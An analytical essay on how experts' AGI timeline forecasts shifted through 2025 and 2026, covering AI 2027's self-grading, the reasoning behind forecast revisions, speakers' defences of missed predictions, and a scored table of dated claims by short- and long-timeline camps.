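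In February and March 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research roughly doubled his probability that AI research would be fully automated in the near future. He defines full automation as the point where firing every human researcher would slow the work by only about 5%. He explained the change in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026).

Greenblatt's median seems to have moved much less. In June 2025 he expected "things going crazy" around 2032. In spring 2026 his median was early 2031 for a somewhat weaker milestone, the point at which a company would rather lose all its human AI researchers than go back to the AI of 2020. So a forecaster can become much more worried about the next three years while barely changing their median. Greenblatt also called his numbers unstable, and said he had lengthened his timelines moderately in one week just by thinking more.

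### Short timelines slipped, and one came back

Since Amodei spoke to Fridman in November 2024, the end of his range has moved from December 2027 to early 2029. 80,000 Hours (2026) reports that in early 2025 he thought a "country of geniuses in a data centre" quite likely within two to three years, and in February 2026 he was still saying one to three years. Anthropic predicted powerful AI by early 2027, which Greenblatt considered unlikely in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*. The deadline for that prediction is months away.

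Kokotajlo's record is the most detailed. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) explains in a note added in November 2025 that 2027 had been the team's single most likely year, but that their medians were somewhat later. The medians were later because AGI could arrive decades after 2027, with no equally early dates possible to offset that. According to 80,000 Hours, the team expected an AI better than any human programmer about a year and a half later than it appears in the story.

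| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median |
|---|---|---|
| While writing AI 2027 | Intelligence explosion | 2027 |
| June 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 |
| About January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI does the research that improves AI, making progress much faster. An automated coder is an AI that writes software well enough that an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it. A superhuman AI researcher comes later, when the company would choose AI researchers working alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI.

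The table has two comparisons from 2026 that track forecasts of the same milestone, and both show rapid change. Kokotajlo's date for the automated coder moved more than a year earlier between January and April, and his date for the superhuman researcher moved about a year earlier between August and November. His co-author Eli Lifland started with a later date for the automated coder but also moved it earlier, from early 2032 to mid-2030. In November, Lifland moved his median for the superhuman researcher from about 2030 to 2027.

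In August, the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, also changed its forecasts to assume that development goes as fast as is technically possible, with no government or company slowing it down. Some of its forecasters had already been assuming this, and others had not thought much about it. A deliberate slowdown would make the actual dates later than the forecast ones.

### Why opinion swung back and forth

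Many forecasters moved in the same direction at the same time, probably because they were reacting to the same few events. In early 2025 the main one was the arrival of OpenAI's reasoning models, o1 and o3. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was confident it knew how to build AGI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought AGI was three to five years away. Enthusiasts hoped that training on verifiable tasks would also make models good at messy ones.

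By autumn 2025 that hope had faded. Models had become much better at mathematics and programming but still could not reliably book a flight. 80,000 Hours attributes more than two-thirds of the reasoning models' improvement to giving them longer to think. Companies could go from no thinking time to a minute per question, but the world did not have enough chips to give ordinary questions ten or a hundred minutes. Karpathy made his estimate of a decade that autumn.

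Forecasters also reconsidered how much automated programming would speed up AI research. AI companies do a lot of work besides programming, and each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last, so a company may need more and more help from AI just to maintain its pace. AI 2027 originally left the growing difficulty of finding improvements out of its model, and including it moved the predicted dates back by one to two years.

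On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected date for AGI moved from July 2031 at the start of 2025 to November 2033 a year later.

Opinion shifted again around December 2025, this time toward earlier dates, mainly because of coding agents. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives several reasons, including that Kokotajlo now thought METR's time horizon was doubling every 4 months rather than every 5.5. He had also assumed that an automated coder would need an 80% horizon of three years, but reduced this to one year after seeing Claude Opus 4.6. With a four-month doubling time, that change alone makes his predicted date for an automated coder about six months earlier.

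Greenblatt had seen AI complete software projects that would take a person months or even years, on tasks where an agent could write its own tests and keep working until its program passed them. He had expected time horizons on such tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, and now thought they were about 20 times as long. But he still found that AI had poor judgment, and that its judgment was improving more slowly than its other abilities.

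The technology probably didn't change direction as sharply as the forecasts did. 80,000 Hours noted in early 2026 that Epoch AI's index of model capabilities had been rising about twice as fast since April 2024 as before, with no sign of a slump in 2025. The organization suggested that steady progress might have made models good enough to use at work, and expected opinion to overshoot in both directions.

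The shift in late 2026 had stronger evidence behind it. In October, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, moved his most likely date for fully self-improving AI from 2028 to 2027. NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) reports that he relied partly on a test of how well models design and interpret experiments. The best model beat experts from leading AI companies at about a thirtieth of the cost. However, the test did not cover choosing which problem to work on, a large part of senior researchers' work.

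On 5 November, METR published a study of Anthropic based on unusually deep access to the company. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI's contribution to research explained perhaps 80% of the acceleration. According to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check an important part of the argument.

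Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, called this report the biggest single reason for their new dates. They estimated when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive in several ways:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only the simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Straight-line projection of AI's research judgment | July to September 2027 |
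| Projection from a general index of AI ability | July to December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because they depend heavily on data about one company, including employees' opinions of their own productivity. Naam draws the opposite conclusion from OpenAI's records of real tasks. Between June and October 2026, the length of tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly than AI 2027 or a projection of METR's trend implied. Anthropic may be ahead of OpenAI in automating research, but it would have to be far ahead to explain the whole difference.

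### How the AI 2027 authors graded themselves

Kokotajlo and his co-authors also updated their dates by comparing real events with a detailed scenario they had written earlier. If events were following roughly the same path, they estimated the pace relative to the scenario and adjusted their forecasts to match. A score of 1 means events are moving as fast as in the scenario, and 0.5 means half as fast.

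In February 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) put the overall pace at about 65%. The individual results varied widely:

| Measure | Scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85%, from 72% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's run rate, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| OpenAI valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Two versions of the forecast | 104% of the pace of one, 66% of the other |
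| Lead of the top American company | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The time horizon has two figures because the original graph contained an error. The lower figure compares reality with that graph, and the higher one compares it with a typical run of the model behind the graph.

The overall score depends on how the predictions are averaged. Treating the 15 predictions individually gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The forecasters, who were scoring their own predictions, grouped them by subject first, which gave 58–66%. They had a good reason to do this, because seven of the 15 were about computing power and would otherwise have dominated the score.

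Second Thoughts, a blog, objected that even 65% was too generous, because the score mostly reflected measures such as benchmarks and data centres, while AI's boost to software research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted for that point. One of the scenario's authors replied that AI companies' revenue, another sign of practical value, had since risen higher than the scenario had predicted. The reply does not fully answer the objection, because the scenario's later events depend on AI speeding up research, which growing sales do not show.

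In the scenario, takeoff starts about 21 months after April 2025. During this takeoff, which takes place in 2027, AI goes from fully automating programming to superintelligence. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the 21 months become 32, so takeoff would begin in late 2027 and end in mid-2029. The authors expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, so they moved this period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

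By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had raised its estimate to 70–90%. Kokotajlo used about 75%, which would put the arrival of the automated coder in mid-2027, and noted that 60% would put it in early 2028.

Part of the rise may come from a change in method. The authors stopped counting predictions about mid-2025 benchmarks, including their SWE-bench prediction, which was one of their worst misses. Dropping these was defensible because predictions for mid-2025 are a poor measure of the current pace, but the two scores are not directly comparable. The authors also admitted that the scenario's events for mid-2026 had mostly not happened. China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort, and the leading American companies were less secure than the scenario assumed.

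Then in November, Lifland and colleagues wrote that METR's estimate put reality five months ahead of the scenario. This figure covers only how much AI is speeding up its own development, so it does not replace the broader score. But in February, their estimates of AI's boost to research, a closely related measure, had been among those furthest behind. Either AI became useful to researchers very quickly in those nine months, or at least one of the estimates is badly wrong. METR's range is wide enough to allow either explanation.

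### When does a revision show a mistake?

A date that keeps slipping may look like proof of a bad forecaster, but it can slip without any mistake. Suppose AGI has a constant hazard rate of 10% a year, which means that in any short period its chance of arriving is 10% times the length of the period in years. The chance that it arrives within *t* years is

1 − e^(−0.1*t*)

If the chance of AGI arriving is a constant 0.1 per year, the cumulative probability reaches 50% after ln(2)/0.1 years, or about 6.9. If a year passes without AGI, the median is still 6.9 years away. Someone who predicted December 2031 at the start of 2025 would therefore predict December 2032 a year later, without having changed their mind.

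The end of Amodei's range has slipped at about this rate, so the slippage alone does not show that he was wrong. The Metaculus date slipped faster, by 28 months in about a year, and the passage of time can explain only 12 of those months. The implied hazard rate fell from about 11% a year to 9%, so forecasters lost less confidence than the 28-month delay suggests.

Legg's fixed date requires the opposite change, a yearly rate that rises as the date gets closer. A 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2028 implied a rate of about 13% a year when he spoke to Patel in October 2023. If he still gives the same answer at the end of 2026, with two years left, the rate will be about 35%.

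The rate may not be constant. Patel argued in 2025 that AGI was much more likely to arrive before 2030 than in any later year, because the growth in training compute would have to slow. If the rate is 10% a year until the end of 2030 and 3% after that, the median at the start of 2025 is early 2034. If AGI has not arrived by the start of 2031, the median moves to 2054, even though the forecaster has not changed the assumed rates.

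A revision shows a mistake if the forecaster could have seen it coming. Anyone who expects to be more confident next month already has a reason to be more confident today. The slipping median is consistent with this rule because the probability of AGI by a fixed date is not expected to rise or fall on average. At a constant rate of 10% a year, the chance of AGI within ten years is 63%. AGI has a 9.5% chance of arriving in the first year, and if it doesn't, the chance of meeting the original deadline falls to 59%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two outcomes average 63%.

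By this standard, some of the revisions made in November 2026 came late. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi argued that people should have made many of them months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying publicly that AI was speeding up their research. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. Someone who thought the company was probably telling the truth should have made most of their revision before METR's report came out. The counterargument is that Anthropic has an interest in making its models sound powerful, so it was reasonable to wait for an outside estimate.

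Kokotajlo and his colleagues took METR's report to show that AI was speeding up progress more than they had expected. Even their most aggressive forecast, from August, gave less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. Such an unlikely result suggests a fault in their model, in METR's estimate or in their reading of that estimate.

In 2023, Erdil thought AI could do any remote job in about 40 years, or around 2063. In November 2026, he said 2040. If his view had not changed, he would still have said 40 years, which means 2066, so his forecast moved by about 26 years rather than 23. Assuming the chance is the same every year within each forecast, his yearly chance rose from 1.7% in 2023 to 2.3% in spring 2025 and about 5% in late 2026.

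In 2025, Barnett asked Erdil why, if all his revisions had made his timeline shorter, he didn't "update all the way" and adopt Barnett's own estimate of 10 to 15 years. Erdil answered that he had not revised often enough to show a bias. He has since shortened his timeline again, to 2040, which is at the late end of Barnett's 2025 range.

Even so, the size of the change does not show that Erdil's 2023 forecast was bad. His 40-year median implied about a 25% chance of AGI by 2040, and he now gives 50%. If forecasters are well calibrated, half the events that reach 50% go on to happen. Only a quarter of the events that start at 25% happen, so up to half of them can reach 50%. A good forecast that starts at 25% could therefore rise as Erdil's did almost half the time.

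## How did speakers explain their misses?

Speakers seldom simply said they had been wrong. Amodei said people had misunderstood his forecast about code, and that AI progress as a whole had matched his expectations to within a year or two. Douglas and Bricken blamed slow progress in computer use on the labs' priorities. Wiblin and Zuckerberg admitted their misses most plainly. Most of the explanations could be true, but few came with a way to test them.

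| Explanation | Who gave it | Could anyone have checked it in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| People misunderstood the claim | Amodei, on code | Yes, if he had said whose code he meant and how to count it |
| Right direction, wrong date | Amodei, on AI progress | Yes, with a margin of error stated beforehand |
| New technology spreads slowly | Amodei, on economic effects | Partly, by looking at the fastest adopters |
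| Nobody worked on it | Douglas and Bricken, on computer use | Only with a definition of "working on it" |
| The obstacle was a different one | Douglas, on agents | Yes, by running the same tasks repeatedly |
| I misjudged the present | Wiblin, on costs; Zuckerberg, on agents | Partly |

### Did people misunderstand Amodei?

In February 2026, Amodei defended his forecast about code by telling Patel that he had meant only lines of code, a weak criterion that Anthropic had met, and that people had mistaken it for a claim about jobs. The Council on Foreign Relations transcript from March 2025 supports him on jobs. The council's president, Michael Froman, had asked whether AI would let people do far more than before or leave everyone idle on a universal basic income. Amodei brought up code in his answer, so it was natural for listeners to connect the two. But he said that human productivity would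 "actually be enhanced" as long as programmers still had small pieces of the work to do. He expected AI to take over those pieces eventually but gave no date, so he was not forecasting mass layoffs within six months.

However, many of his critics had not made this mistake. After the six months had passed, The Information asked Anthropic's own chatbot, Claude, to grade the forecast, and it gave an F. It estimated that AI was generating about 40% of all code, and 20% to 25% of the code that companies put to use. A chatbot's summary of industry surveys is a poor source for exact figures, but The Information had asked about code, not jobs. Redwood Research also counted lines of code, looking only at Anthropic, and still concluded that the forecast had failed.

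Amodei also did not treat the criterion as weak when he claimed success. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code* reports that when he called the forecast "absolutely true now" in 2025, he added that teams were roughly ten times as productive. Yet he told Patel in February 2026 that coding models were speeding up Anthropic's overall progress by perhaps 15% to 20%, up from about 5% six months earlier. These figures measure different things, so they can both be right. But if AI made coding ten times as fast and the whole company only 5% faster, coding must have been only about 5% of the work that set the company's pace, which few people who heard "ten times" would have guessed.

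He could have prevented most of the confusion in March 2025 by naming a measure, such as the share of merged lines of code at Anthropic written by AI, and saying how he expected the number of engineers to change. Redwood Research agreed that people often misinterpret him, but was more worried by his reluctance to admit a miss than by the boldness of his forecasts. It pointed out that he had an incentive to suggest both that he was right and that AI was moving fast.

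### A year or two either way

Amodei told Patel that AI had improved about as he expected over the previous three years, with "plus or minus a year or two here and there". He admitted that he might not have predicted how far ahead coding would get.

An error of a year is small in a ten-year forecast and very large in a six-month one, so it is fairer to compare how long something took with how long the speaker expected it to take. Amodei's one-year forecast for SWE-bench took about 17 months to come true, or 1.4 times as long as he expected. By Redwood Research's estimates, his forecast about code would take two to more than three times as long as he expected. Both forecasts may have been less than a year late, but the one about code was much worse by this measure. With two extra years, he could have claimed success on it at any time up to September 2027.

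A margin of error is more convincing if the speaker gives it beforehand, as Amodei did for his largest claim. In March 2025, he told the Council on Foreign Relations that models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners would arrive in two, three or "maybe four years", and put his confidence at 70% or 80%. If no such model exists by March 2029, the end of that range, his Brier score for this forecast will be between 0.49 and 0.64, and he won't be able to say he had always allowed for a longer delay.

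In February 2026, he told Patel he put the odds at 50% within one to three years, or by about February 2029, and at 90% within ten years. If both sets of numbers refer to timing, his confidence in a date by early 2029 fell from 70% or 80% to about 50% in eleven months, though he said progress had gone roughly as expected. But he may have meant the earlier figure as his confidence in the general idea, since he contrasted it with the technology stopping where it was.

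Under his newer numbers, he could also miss the 2029 date and still consistently claim an 80% chance of success by 2036. If he gives 50% to the first three years and 90% to all ten, the last seven years account for 40 of the 50 percentage points left after a miss. He could then fairly describe his view as "right direction, wrong date", though success by 2029, which he had given a 50% chance, would not have happened.

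### Is slow adoption an excuse?

Amodei predicted in 2023 that a model would be able to pass for an educated person in an hour's conversation, and Patel thought he had been right. But Patel had privately, and wrongly, expected such a model to automate large parts of white-collar work.

Amodei attributed gaps like this to diffusion, the time a technology takes to spread through the economy. He described two fast curves, one for what models can do and one for how quickly firms make use of them. A single developer can start using Claude Code easily. A large company adopts it many months later than a start-up does, because lawyers and security staff have to approve it, and managers have to justify the cost and plan a rollout to perhaps 3,000 developers.

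Patel replied that diffusion was "cope", a comforting story people tell when a model can't do something. He argued that an AI should be much easier for a company to bring in than a new employee. It can read all of the company's messages and files in minutes, its copies can share what they know, and an employer that has vetted one copy has vetted them all. Hiring people is slow and risky, yet employers pay more than $50 trillion in wages because people are useful.

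Amodei said that the delays were real and did not come only from the models' limitations. But he conceded that AGI had not arrived. If a "country of geniuses in a data center" existed, he said, "we would know it", and so would everyone in Washington. This concession makes his position more reasonable, because he can use slow adoption only to explain why the money arrives later than the ability, not to argue that AGI is already here and unnoticed.

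Patel's podcast offers one test of this explanation, because it has almost no barriers to adoption. In May 2025, he told Douglas and Bricken that he had tried to use models for his own work and they fell short because they lacked abilities that people have, "not because somebody vetoed it". Nine months later, he was still hiring people for jobs such as choosing the best clips from a transcript. He rated the models' work on this task at about seven out of ten, but said they did not improve with his feedback as an employee would.

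Anthropic is an even better test, since no company has more reason to use Claude. Amodei reported a speed-up of only 15% to 20% there, which slow purchasing by customers cannot explain. Either the models were not good enough, or coding was not what held the research back. Amodei also named a shortcoming of the models themselves, telling Patel that wider use was blocked partly because they had not yet mastered computers.

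Diffusion is a good explanation for why large firms lag behind start-ups, but not for disappointing results at firms that adopted AI straight away. On that point, Patel has the better argument. Amodei did at least limit how long the excuse could last. He thought trillions of dollars in revenue might follow a "country of geniuses" within one or two years, or possibly five, though he doubted it would take that long.

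### Nobody worked on it

Douglas blamed the slow progress in computer use on the labs' focus on coding. He told Patel in May 2025 that outsiders overestimate how organised the labs are. He said the labs do not have a thousand people perfecting computer use, and that a rushed, fast-growing staff does the best it can on every part of a model. Bricken said he had five projects for people in a fellowship programme but was supervising only one.

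This is plausible, and some later evidence supports it. Amodei recalled in February 2026 that Anthropic's score on OSWorld, the test of desktop computer use, had risen from about 15% to between 65% and 70% in fifteen months. We would expect that if the main thing missing had been effort. But agents still did badly on the harder version of OSWorld released later, so lack of effort was probably not the whole problem.

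A speaker who attaches this explanation to a forecast can use it to excuse a miss. Douglas, for example, said that an agent could do Patel's taxes if someone at a lab cared. Patel sensibly suggested that the forecast include the chance that someone would care. Suppose Douglas had given a 40% chance that a lab would try and a 90% chance of success if it did. His forecast for a lab building a reliable tax agent would have been 36%, and a scorer could have judged each part separately.

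"Caring" would also need a definition. Douglas mostly defined it when he said that one person could solve the problem in a month. A lab would meet the condition if it spent at least that much work training a model to do taxes. Labs rarely publish such details, so a scorer could instead use a public sign, such as a lab selling a tax service or reporting a score for tax returns when it releases a model.

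Patel also pointed out that if agents can do taxes only after a lab trains them on taxes, they have not learned to handle unfamiliar work in general. Bricken disagreed and thought an agent might manage without special training. Douglas expected mistakes but noted that people make mistakes on their taxes too.

### A different obstacle

In 2024, Douglas said that "nines of reliability" were holding agents back. The phrase refers to the success rate at each step of a long job, as measured by the number of nines in 99%, 99.9% and so on.

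A year later, Douglas told Patel that this was probably not the real limit. He said agents could handle very difficult but narrow problems if they had the relevant information. They struggled when a job was vague, involved changes to many files, or required them to explore and try things. He now thought that how well agents do depends on whether they get good feedback on their work.

Bricken thought the old explanation had clearly been right in early 2024, when people used models by copying text in and out of a chat window, and that it was still right. He said that with careful instructions and the right tools, models could already do much more than most users realised, which suggested that they had the ability but did not show it consistently. Anthropic's early computer-use agent had planned a camping trip for him very well, including navigating a government booking site.

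The two explanations predict different results when an agent repeats a task. If random slips were the only problem, an agent that succeeds half the time and attempts each task four times would get the same result every time on only one task in eight. METR's repeated runs of GPT-5 gave the same result every time on about two-thirds of the tasks. This favours Douglas's explanation, because it suggests that success usually depends on something about the task itself.

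Bricken's explanation fits Wiblin's account of late 2025 somewhat better, because Wiblin thinks agents became useful when errors at each step became rare. Both obstacles were probably real, and their importance depends on the task.

Changing a diagnosis is more useful than most excuses because it leads to new predictions. But it is hard to say how wrong Douglas had been about the pace of progress. Patel regretted that they had not recorded any predictions in 2024. Douglas recalled that software agents were "roughly on track" with what he had expected, but this is weak evidence because people tend to remember their old expectations as more accurate than they were.

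### Wiblin and Zuckerberg on being wrong

In July 2026, Wiblin called his piece from January "what might just be the worst-timed thing I've ever published". He wrote it to explain why experts' AGI timelines had lengthened during 2025, but by the time it came out, opinion had shifted back toward shorter ones.

Most of Wiblin's account of 2025 was sound, but his biggest mistake was about cost. He had argued that models were improving largely because they spent longer on each question, and that AI was heading towards costing more than the people it would replace. Redwood Research later analysed METR's tests and found that AI's cost had stayed at around 3% of a person's cost for the same task. Models were producing much more text mainly because people were giving them bigger jobs, which would also take a person longer. At 3%, a company could let a model think for about 30 times as long and still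 pay no more than it would for a person. Wiblin said he had to withdraw the argument partially or even significantly, though he noted that this was one analysis of one benchmark.

Wiblin could have discovered at least part of this in January by comparing the cost of AI with the cost of human work on the same tasks. 80,000 Hours had already added a correction in February, saying that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls five- to tenfold a year, and that one of the piece's most striking figures, for the inefficiency of reinforcement learning, came from limited data on older models. The original also included a warning that held up better than its argument. Wiblin said he was not very confident in his reasoning, because AI companies had always found something new to scale up when an old method stopped producing gains.

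Wiblin then listed the evidence that had changed his mind. Five items pointed to earlier AGI, including the arrival of useful agents about a year sooner than he might have guessed. One item, the models' continuing weakness at messy work, pointed to later AGI. Overall, he shortened his timeline by about a year. In January he would have been "pretty shocked" by fully automated AI research in 2027, but by July he could imagine it. Listeners can see how much each piece of evidence counted, which is more informative than a general admission of error.

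Zuckerberg made his admission less publicly, at a staff meeting on 2 July 2026. He said that agents' progress over at least the previous four months "hasn't really accelerated in the way that we expected". Reuters reported the remarks from a recording of the meeting, in a story carried by Aaj TV as *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI agent tech progressing slower than expected* (2026). He said that when Meta planned its reorganisation in January and February, executives were "super optimistic" about tools such as Claude Code, and his top people worried that the company would adapt too slowly. In May, alongside its layoffs, Meta moved roughly 7,000 people to teams focused on AI.

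Zuckerberg also conceded that executives had misjudged the timing of the changes. But he was explaining a plan from early 2026 and did not revisit his 2025 podcast claims. The best models continued to improve on METR's tests that spring, so the disappointment may have had as much to do with how Meta used agents as with the agents themselves. According to Aaj TV, he then forecast that Meta would start to see more significant benefits from its AI investments within three to six months. The six months end on 2 January 2027, but he did not say what would count as a significant benefit.

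### The same defences in politics

The psychologist Philip Tetlock found similar explanations among experts on politics. For his book *Expert Political Judgment*, he asked a range of experts for forecasts and waited to see what happened. The project ran for almost 20 years, according to Collins in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. The book catalogues the defences experts used when they were wrong, which CXO Advisory, an investment research site, summarises as wrong timing, a close call and bad luck.

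Amodei's "year or two" is a defence that only his timing was off. His claims that AI wrote "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code, or 90% of it on many teams, are a defence that he was almost right. He has also prepared a bad-luck defence, which is acceptable because he told Patel in advance that he allowed about a 5% chance for disasters such as turmoil at several AI companies or an invasion of Taiwan that destroyed its chip factories. If AGI is late and no such disaster has happened, he can't blame bad luck.

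Any of these defences can be true. A timing defence is true if the event soon follows, as it did with SWE-bench, and a close-call defence is true if someone has measured how close it was. Tetlock's catalogue is worrying because experts can use the defences whatever happens. Effective Altruism's *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock* gives the example of Mikhail Gorbachev's Soviet reforms, which neither American liberals nor conservatives had expected. Liberals had feared that President Reagan was driving the Soviets back towards Stalinism, and conservatives had thought the system could not change. Afterwards, almost everyone felt they had been right in some way. Conservatives, for example, said American pressure had forced the change.

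80,000 Hours quotes Patel's remark that models were becoming more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predicted, but more useful at the slower rate people with long timelines predicted. Either group could cite part of this remark to defend its predictions.

Tetlock compared how far experts changed their minds with how far they should have under Bayes' rule. Suppose a forecaster is 80% sure of their view and agrees beforehand that a particular result would be four times as likely if their rival were right. If that result occurs, the odds that the forecaster is right fall from 4:1 to 1:1, so their confidence should fall to 50%. A forecaster who explains the result away and stays at 80% has ignored their earlier judgment of how likely it was under each view.

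Podcast guests rarely agree in advance to precise tests of their predictions, but Chollet came close when he told Patel what a high score on his puzzles would mean. After o3 scored high, he shortened his timeline, though he could have kept his old one by insisting that o3 was not really a language model.

### Did one camp admit errors more readily?

These examples do not show that either camp was more honest. Amodei and Kokotajlo both have short timelines, but Amodei was the most reluctant to concede a miss, while Kokotajlo helped grade AI 2027 in public and reported that events were running behind its timeline. Karpathy, who has longer timelines, quickly acknowledged that his description of agents was out of date.

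Christiano made a more general admission in March 2026, writing in a passage Wiblin quotes that the world was "around the 90th percentile" of his timelines from 2019 and 2021. He apparently meant that AI had advanced faster than in about 90% of the futures he had thought possible. He added that there was no longer strong quantitative evidence against transformative AI coming soon. A 90th-percentile outcome does not prove that his forecast was bad, since a well-calibrated forecaster should see one that extreme about 10% of the time.

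Other sceptics have changed their forecasts a great deal. 80,000 Hours cites the policy researcher Helen Toner on two prominent critics of the industry's optimism, Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun. She notes that they once thought AI able to replace a human worker was decades away, if it was coming at all, and now expect it in about ten years. Erdil has moved his date even further. A new date is not necessarily an admission of error, because a forecaster can change it without saying what was wrong with the old one.

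The sample is also lopsided. People with short timelines have had more misses to explain because they made more claims whose dates have already passed. Amodei had to defend his forecast because Patel interviewed him again, and Zuckerberg's remarks became public only because Reuters heard a recording. Wiblin makes programmes about AGI timelines, so correcting himself is part of his job. A fair comparison would list every missed claim by a fixed group of speakers and record what the speaker said about each one over the following year.

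Critics also affect how willing people are to make specific predictions. An executive who says only that AI will be "transformative" never has to explain a miss. Redwood Research worried that its own post on Amodei might discourage company leaders from making clear predictions, and promised to praise those who made them.

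## Which camp's near-term claims did better?

Speakers with short timelines have a fairly good record. Of the ten dated claims they made that can be scored so far, seven came true on time. But speakers with long timelines made so few dated claims that there is almost nothing to compare this with. The subject of a claim mattered more than the speaker's camp. Among the claims that can be scored, all those about money or data centres came true on time, while all those about AI taking over programming work missed their deadlines.

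The table lists the claims from earlier sections that had deadlines, plus one by Erdil about booking flights. It leaves out predicted dates for AGI itself, which are all still in the future.

| Speaker | Camp | Month | Claim | Deadline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel's friends | Short | Jun 2024 | Language models learn to reason by trial and reward | Jun 2026 | Met on time |
| Aschenbrenner | Short | Jun 2024 | Largest training cluster reaches 1 GW | Dec 2026 | Met on time |
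| Aschenbrenner | Short | Jun 2024 | AI revenue near $100 billion a year | Dec 2026 | Met on time |
| Aschenbrenner | Short | Jun 2024 | $1 trillion of AI investment | Dec 2027 | Still open |
| Aschenbrenner | Short | Jun 2024 | Largest training cluster reaches 10 GW | Dec 2028 | Still open |
| Amodei | Short | Nov 2024 | 90% on SWE-bench | Nov 2025 | Met late |
| Amodei | Short | Nov 2024 | Clusters cost billions, then perhaps over $10 billion | Dec 2026 | Met on time |
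| Amodei | Short | Nov 2024 | Ambitions for $100 billion clusters | Dec 2027 | Met on time |
| Amodei | Short | Nov 2024 | Clusters can run millions of copies of a model | Nov 2027 | Still open |
| Amodei | Short | Mar 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | Sep 2025 | Missed |
| Amodei | Short | Mar 2025 | AI writes essentially all code | Mar 2026 | Missed |
| Douglas and Bricken | Short | May 2025 | Agents do a couple of hours of independent work | May 2026 | Met on time |
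| Douglas and Bricken | Short | May 2025 | Agents do a junior engineer's day | May 2026 | Met on time |
| Douglas | Short | May 2025 | Photoshop edits and flight booking | May 2026 | Cannot be scored |
| Douglas | Short | May 2025 | Clicks through tax software | May 2026 | Cannot be scored |
| Douglas | Short | May 2025 | Reliably handles expense receipts | Dec 2026 | Still open |
| Douglas | Short | May 2025 | Flags its own doubts | Dec 2026 | Still open |
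| Douglas | Short | May 2025 | Does a person's full taxes, if a lab cares | Dec 2026 | Still open |
| Erdil | Long | Spring 2025 | OpenAI takes in about $12 billion | Dec 2025 | Met on time |
| Erdil | Long | Apr 2025 | AI can book a flight | Dec 2025 | Cannot be scored |
| Karpathy | Long | Oct 2025 | Agents need about a decade | Oct 2035 | Still open |
| Amodei | Neither | Aug 2023 | Seems well educated for an hour | Aug 2026 | Cannot be scored |
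| Zuckerberg | Neither | Apr 2024 | No gigawatt data centre in 2025 | Dec 2025 | Met on time |
| Schulman | Neither | May 2024 | A model carries out a whole coding project | May 2026 | Met on time |
| Chollet | Neither | Jun 2024 | Doubts a language model will reach 80% on ARC | Jun 2025 | Missed |
| Chollet | Neither | Jun 2024 | Second version of ARC | Dec 2024 | Met late |
| Knoop | Neither | Jun 2024 | Nobody wins the main ARC prize | Dec 2024 | Met on time |
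| Zuckerberg | Neither | Jan 2025 | AI as a mid-level engineer | Dec 2025 | Missed, probably |
| Weil | Neither | Mar 2025 | AI passes people at competitive programming | Dec 2025 | Met on time |
| Zuckerberg | Neither | Apr 2025 | AI writes most code for Meta's AI efforts | Oct 2026 | Cannot be scored |
| Patel | Neither | Jun 2025 | AI does his business taxes (50%) | Dec 2028 | Still open |

Douglas gave Patel no date for AGI, but he counts as a short-timeline speaker here because he also said in 2025 that models able to automate any white-collar job were "near guaranteed" by the end of the decade, as quoted in Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*.

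In April 2025, Erdil told Patel that AI could not yet book a flight properly. Patel asked how much Erdil would change his mind if AI could do so by the end of 2026. Erdil said it probably would by the end of 2025, but that this would matter little because booking is only a small part of a travel agent's job. AI still could not book flights reliably that autumn, so he was probably too optimistic. But he did not say how often AI would have to succeed, so his claim gets the same verdict as Douglas's. Erdil thought full automation was twenty years away, yet he gave an earlier date for this task than Douglas, who worked at an AI lab.

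### Counting the verdicts

| Camp | Met on time | Met late | Missed | Still open | Cannot be scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 7 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Long | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

| Kind of claim | Met on time | Met late | Missed | Still open | Cannot be scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and model abilities | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| AI taking over programming work | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
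| Agents | 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Money and computing power | 6 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Four of the short camp's seven successes were about money or computing power. Of its six claims on other subjects, three came true on time, and in the other three the camp expected AI to advance faster than it did. If Douglas and Bricken belong in neither camp, the short camp's overall record falls from seven out of ten to five out of eight.

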